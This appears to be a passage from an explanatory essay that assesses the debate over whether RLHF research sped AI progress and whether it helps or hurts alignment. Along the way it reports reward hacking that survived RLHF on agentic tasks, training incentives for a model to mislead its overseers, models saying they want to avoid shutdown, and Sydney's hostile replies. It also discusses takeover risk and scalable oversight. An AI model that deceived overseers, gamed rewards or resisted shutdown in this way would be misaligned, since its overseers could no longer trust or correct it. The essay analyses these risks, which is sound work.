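Richard Ngo, a former safety researcher at DeepMind who later worked at OpenAI, sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* (2026). He cites contractors' preference for a small InstructGPT over a model more than a hundred times larger. He describes the larger model as having had supervised fine-tuning, but it was the original GPT-3, which had not. Contractors also clearly preferred InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size, but that doesn't show that a supervised chatbot would have failed commercially. The *LIMA* experiment suggests otherwise, since fine-tuning on 1,000 well-chosen examples was enough for a model to compete with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

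Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on the company's early chatbot Sparrow: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But Hassabis was comparing RLHF with raw networks, which nobody disputes made poor chatbots.

RLHF may help more with a chatbot's worst answers than with its typical ones. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries about the worst answers, so averages may be the wrong thing to compare. Habryka thought RLHF gave developers finer control over what a model wouldn't say, and that the lack of this control had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because the underlying models were much weaker.

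Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, is weak evidence about RLHF. Microsoft released it in early 2023, and it soon became known for erratic and hostile replies. Habryka took it as an example of what a company gets from the next best alternative to RLHF, and called it economically unviable. Ngo also treats it as evidence that RLHF made ChatGPT usable. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, at least when Habryka relied on it. Defenders of RLHF also pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 didn't, which suggests that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Habryka suggested a bet that would have been more informative. He predicted that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with supervised training alone, its failures would remain much worse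 than ChatGPT's.

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, someone else might have developed the method. Christiano noted that John Schulman's team made ChatGPT, and that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka didn't accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team at a company with no ties to the original researchers. The only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

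This defence also reduces the credit that RLHF's developers can claim. If others would have built the method two years later, the early work brought forward both its commercial effects and its research benefits by two years. Christiano accepts that the early work mostly changed the timing, but says the same is true of almost everything in science and engineering. He also thinks it pushed people towards a cleaner method than the improvised fixes they might otherwise have used.

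### Estimates of the time lost

Habryka checked his $10 billion figure against total AI investment, which he guessed was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year worldwide. He guessed that this total could vary by about 50% from year to year and that successful products accounted for about half of the variation. That comes to $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of it. He didn't think this share was too large for the most successful AI product so far.

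Christiano had objected that if ChatGPT mattered this much, the combined effects of everything else of similar importance would far exceed the actual variation. He later pointed out a flaw in that objection, which is that the variances of independent effects add up, so a hundred effects of $10 billion each produce a standard deviation of √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion. Many things can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without contradiction.

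Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one or two weeks. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If the extra investment lasted only a year, he thought the effect would be less than a week. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

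Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and so have three to five times the effect of ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate seems to come from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He also worried that regulation would be harder with Microsoft and Google competing, although another participant thought large companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

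These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, which he called a wild guess. All of these figures are sensitive to the total investment assumed. Another participant guessed that the major companies were investing only about $50 billion a year between them, and $10 billion would be a fifth of that.

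Christiano himself expects most of the useful safety work to happen late, when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. If so, even a few lost weeks would be unusually valuable. To make up for that loss, on Habryka's figures, early RLHF research would have to be worth at least one or two months of the whole field's work at that stage. That is possible if it made the later work much more productive, but neither Christiano nor Habryka tried to estimate this benefit.

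### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that the delay from avoiding RLHF would have been less useful than it sounds, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested heavily and made faster progress once they realised their mistake. Safety researchers call this build-up of unused potential an overhang. By the same reasoning, he preferred that training a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending has less room to jump when it is already high.

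Ngo thinks that safety researchers used this argument to justify almost anything. Some used it to justify improving algorithms, others to justify raising investment or showing people what models could do, and each assumed that a different shortage would slow progress later. But if safety researchers find reasons to relieve every shortage, none is left to slow progress. He adds that many of the same people now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone, in which case hardware limits wouldn't slow progress later either.

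The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replying to Ngo, defended most of Christiano's case but agreed that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an overview from March 2026, also casts doubt on them, since it describes continued exponential improvement, possibly with a recent acceleration as AI helps to develop AI. A defender could reply that progress would have been even faster after a delay. Nobody can test that, and an argument that fits both slowing and accelerating progress is a poor reason to speed progress up.

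### False security

Critics also say that RLHF removes only the faults people can see. A rude or obviously unreliable model gives a company a reason to look for the cause. After some preference training, the same model may seem harmless, and politicians and researchers may conclude that the problem is under control.

Christiano replies that researchers can still study models that haven't had RLHF. They can also train a model with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He argues that RLHF makes it easier to produce the failures that worry safety researchers most, in which a model misleads its overseer. He also thinks that without RLHF, companies would have used cruder fixes for embarrassing behaviour rather than looking for deeper ones. Other defenders add that a little RLHF is enough to make a model look aligned, so safety researchers couldn't have prevented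 that by refusing to work on the method.

The Anthropic reward-hacking study supports part of each argument. Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversation but left much of its misalignment in place on agentic tasks, which is the kind of false reassurance critics describe. But the researchers found this by deliberately training a faulty model and testing it before and after RLHF, as Christiano's reply suggests. The reply works best for researchers inside AI companies, though, because outsiders often can't get the pre-RLHF versions of leading models.

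It is less clear how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to hide their faults. Chandna and colleagues, who criticised the main experiment on this question, accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people and has done so in released products. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, and doubt that the experiment shows much about how strong the incentive is when paid annotators give the feedback.

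### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

Some critics think that RLHF is more dangerous than other ways of making a language model useful. They point out that human feedback contains systematic errors, such as approving a well-argued but made-up answer more readily than "I don't know". In the text a base model learned from, sounding right and being right tend to go together. Reinforcement learning trains the model to sound right, which can break this connection. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and filters its answers, so it selects among answers for which the connection still holds.

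The model with three abilities mentioned earlier shows how this could happen. Let a, b and c be the quality it achieves on a particular answer in writing what is both true and persuasive, what is merely true, and what is merely persuasive. Let x, y and z be the shares of its effort, which add up to 1. Then

truth = x × a + y × b

persuasiveness = x × a + z × c

Suppose a and b average 10, c averages 11, and all three vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. If the model starts with equal shares, its answers average 6.7 for truth and 7 for persuasiveness. Each extra point of persuasiveness comes with half a point of truth on average, because half of the variation in persuasiveness comes from a. If people keep only the most persuasive 1 in about 160 answers, those answers average 11 for persuasiveness and 8.7 for truth.

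If reinforcement learning can change only the shares, and rewards only persuasiveness, it puts all the effort into the ability that is most persuasive on average, which is the third. Persuasiveness again averages 11, but truth falls to zero. If a had averaged 12, training would have put all the effort into the first ability, and truth would have risen to 12. A small difference in averages therefore determines whether the result is excellent or terrible.

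The first reply is that the example leaves out the KL penalty, under which the ideal policy favours high-reward answers much as filtering does. Christiano added that, with a penalty, training can do worse than filtering in this way only because the example's model has just three fixed abilities to mix. The example's creators agreed but weren't confident that real networks could match the ideal policy closely.

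Even with the penalty, the two methods can give different results. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one terrible sentence that the reward model wrongly scores at 100,000. Filtering for rewards above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary sentences, so the terrible one appears about once in 10,000 draws. Under the exponential formula, keeping its probability below about half requires exp(beta × 100,000) to be less than a million, so beta must be below about 0.00014. At that value, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training has almost no effect. Developers can avoid this problem by capping rewards at 100.

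Experiments support the critics less than their examples do. Gao and colleagues found that for a given learned score, best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached similar gold scores, although reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point. Going by the three-ability example, best-of-N should have done clearly better. But the experiment couldn't test the effect of mistaken human judgement, which is these critics' main worry.

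Defenders also argue that RLHF could be the safer choice because it gets better performance from the same model. Suppose a task requires a score of 70, and that RLHF raises a base model's score by 40% while careful prompting raises it by 20%. A base model that scores 50 is then good enough with RLHF, but prompting requires one that scores about 58. If each model's full ability is twice its base score, the weaker model could reach 100 and the stronger one 117. A developer who thought that models became able to outwit their overseers at 105 should then choose RLHF. This assumes that RLHF doesn't bring out dangerous abilities more than useful ones, which nobody in the exchange demonstrated.

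Another worry is that RLHF moves a model away from ordinary human text in unpredictable ways and makes it more like an agent with goals of its own. Some of the evidence was mistaken. A widely discussed account of strange, repetitive behaviour after RLHF turned out to describe text-davinci-002, which hadn't been trained with RLHF. Anthropic researchers found that RLHF models gave answers expressing a desire to avoid being shut down, but they found much the same in large models that had only been pretrained.

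### Progress on RLHF and progress on alignment

Christiano agrees almost entirely with the critics on one point. He rejects what he calls a vague association between "RLHF progress" and "alignment progress", and says research on RLHF needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. Reducing the number of comparisons the method needs could let careful experts replace hurried contractors, but it also makes commercial training cheaper. Other defenders of the early work therefore don't usually recommend such research, and prefer work on assisted oversight or on training against inputs chosen to make the model misbehave.

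Ngo argues that AI companies had already lost this distinction. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet. Researchers presented it partly as alignment work, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. ChatGPT later reused much of its code, and a researcher from the time described the product to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". DeepMind presented Sparrow as an improvement in alignment, and it became important for Gemini, Google's commercial model.

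Ngo gives Anthropic's first paper on a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as another example. The researchers were creating an assistant, not correcting an existing one, and Ngo finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as working directly on alignment. A defender could answer that researchers need an assistant to study how assistants go wrong. That is a good reason to build one for research, but a weaker reason to build and sell a better one each year.

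In *Is OpenAI OK?*, the essayist Gwern accepts the critics' claim that safety research has often made AI more capable, but draws a commercial conclusion from it. He says companies that want capable AI should hire safety researchers, and those that drive them out will fall behind in the long run.

### Judgements from 2026

Ngo's essay is the most detailed retrospective by someone who worked inside these companies. He complains that researchers who wanted to reduce the danger repeatedly found reasons to do what a company seeking capable AI would have wanted anyway, and that few of them have examined this in public. He gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective, but considers it defensive. Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thinks judging that would take more large-scale prediction than he can do reliably.

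Ngo also says that RLHF was supposed to lead to better forms of oversight and that, for the most part, these never came. This is too strong as a claim about research, because the debate training by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind builds directly on the 2018 proposals and slowed the exploitation of a weak judge. It would be fairer to say that the work has come late and that its use in finished products remains unproven. Christiano had already conceded something similar when he wrote that the objection he found most compelling was that methods such as debate didn't work well with models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited for larger ones. He had expected the methods to give useful results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

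The head of Anthropic's oversight team says he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and defends studying plain human feedback before debate. He argues that if someone had tried debate first and it had worked, nobody could have told whether the debate had helped or the human labels alone had been enough. He also thinks things could have been worse, since current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, reason in text that people can read, and can help with tasks that no program can check. He accepts that some of this was luck, but thinks safety research contributed. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of them to luck.

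If the defenders are right, experience with each generation of models should make the next one easier to oversee, and overseers should keep up as the models' work becomes harder to judge. Ngo, by contrast, expects most research on scalable oversight to be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not good enough to supervise much more capable ones. The evidence so far fits both predictions. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes.

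The Anthropic researcher describes a plan in which each generation of AI must not take over and must be useful enough to help make the next one safe. Ngo objects that developers have no reliable measure of how close a model is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed. He would rather track whether people gain more power from deploying a model than the model gains for itself, but he admits this is hard to define.
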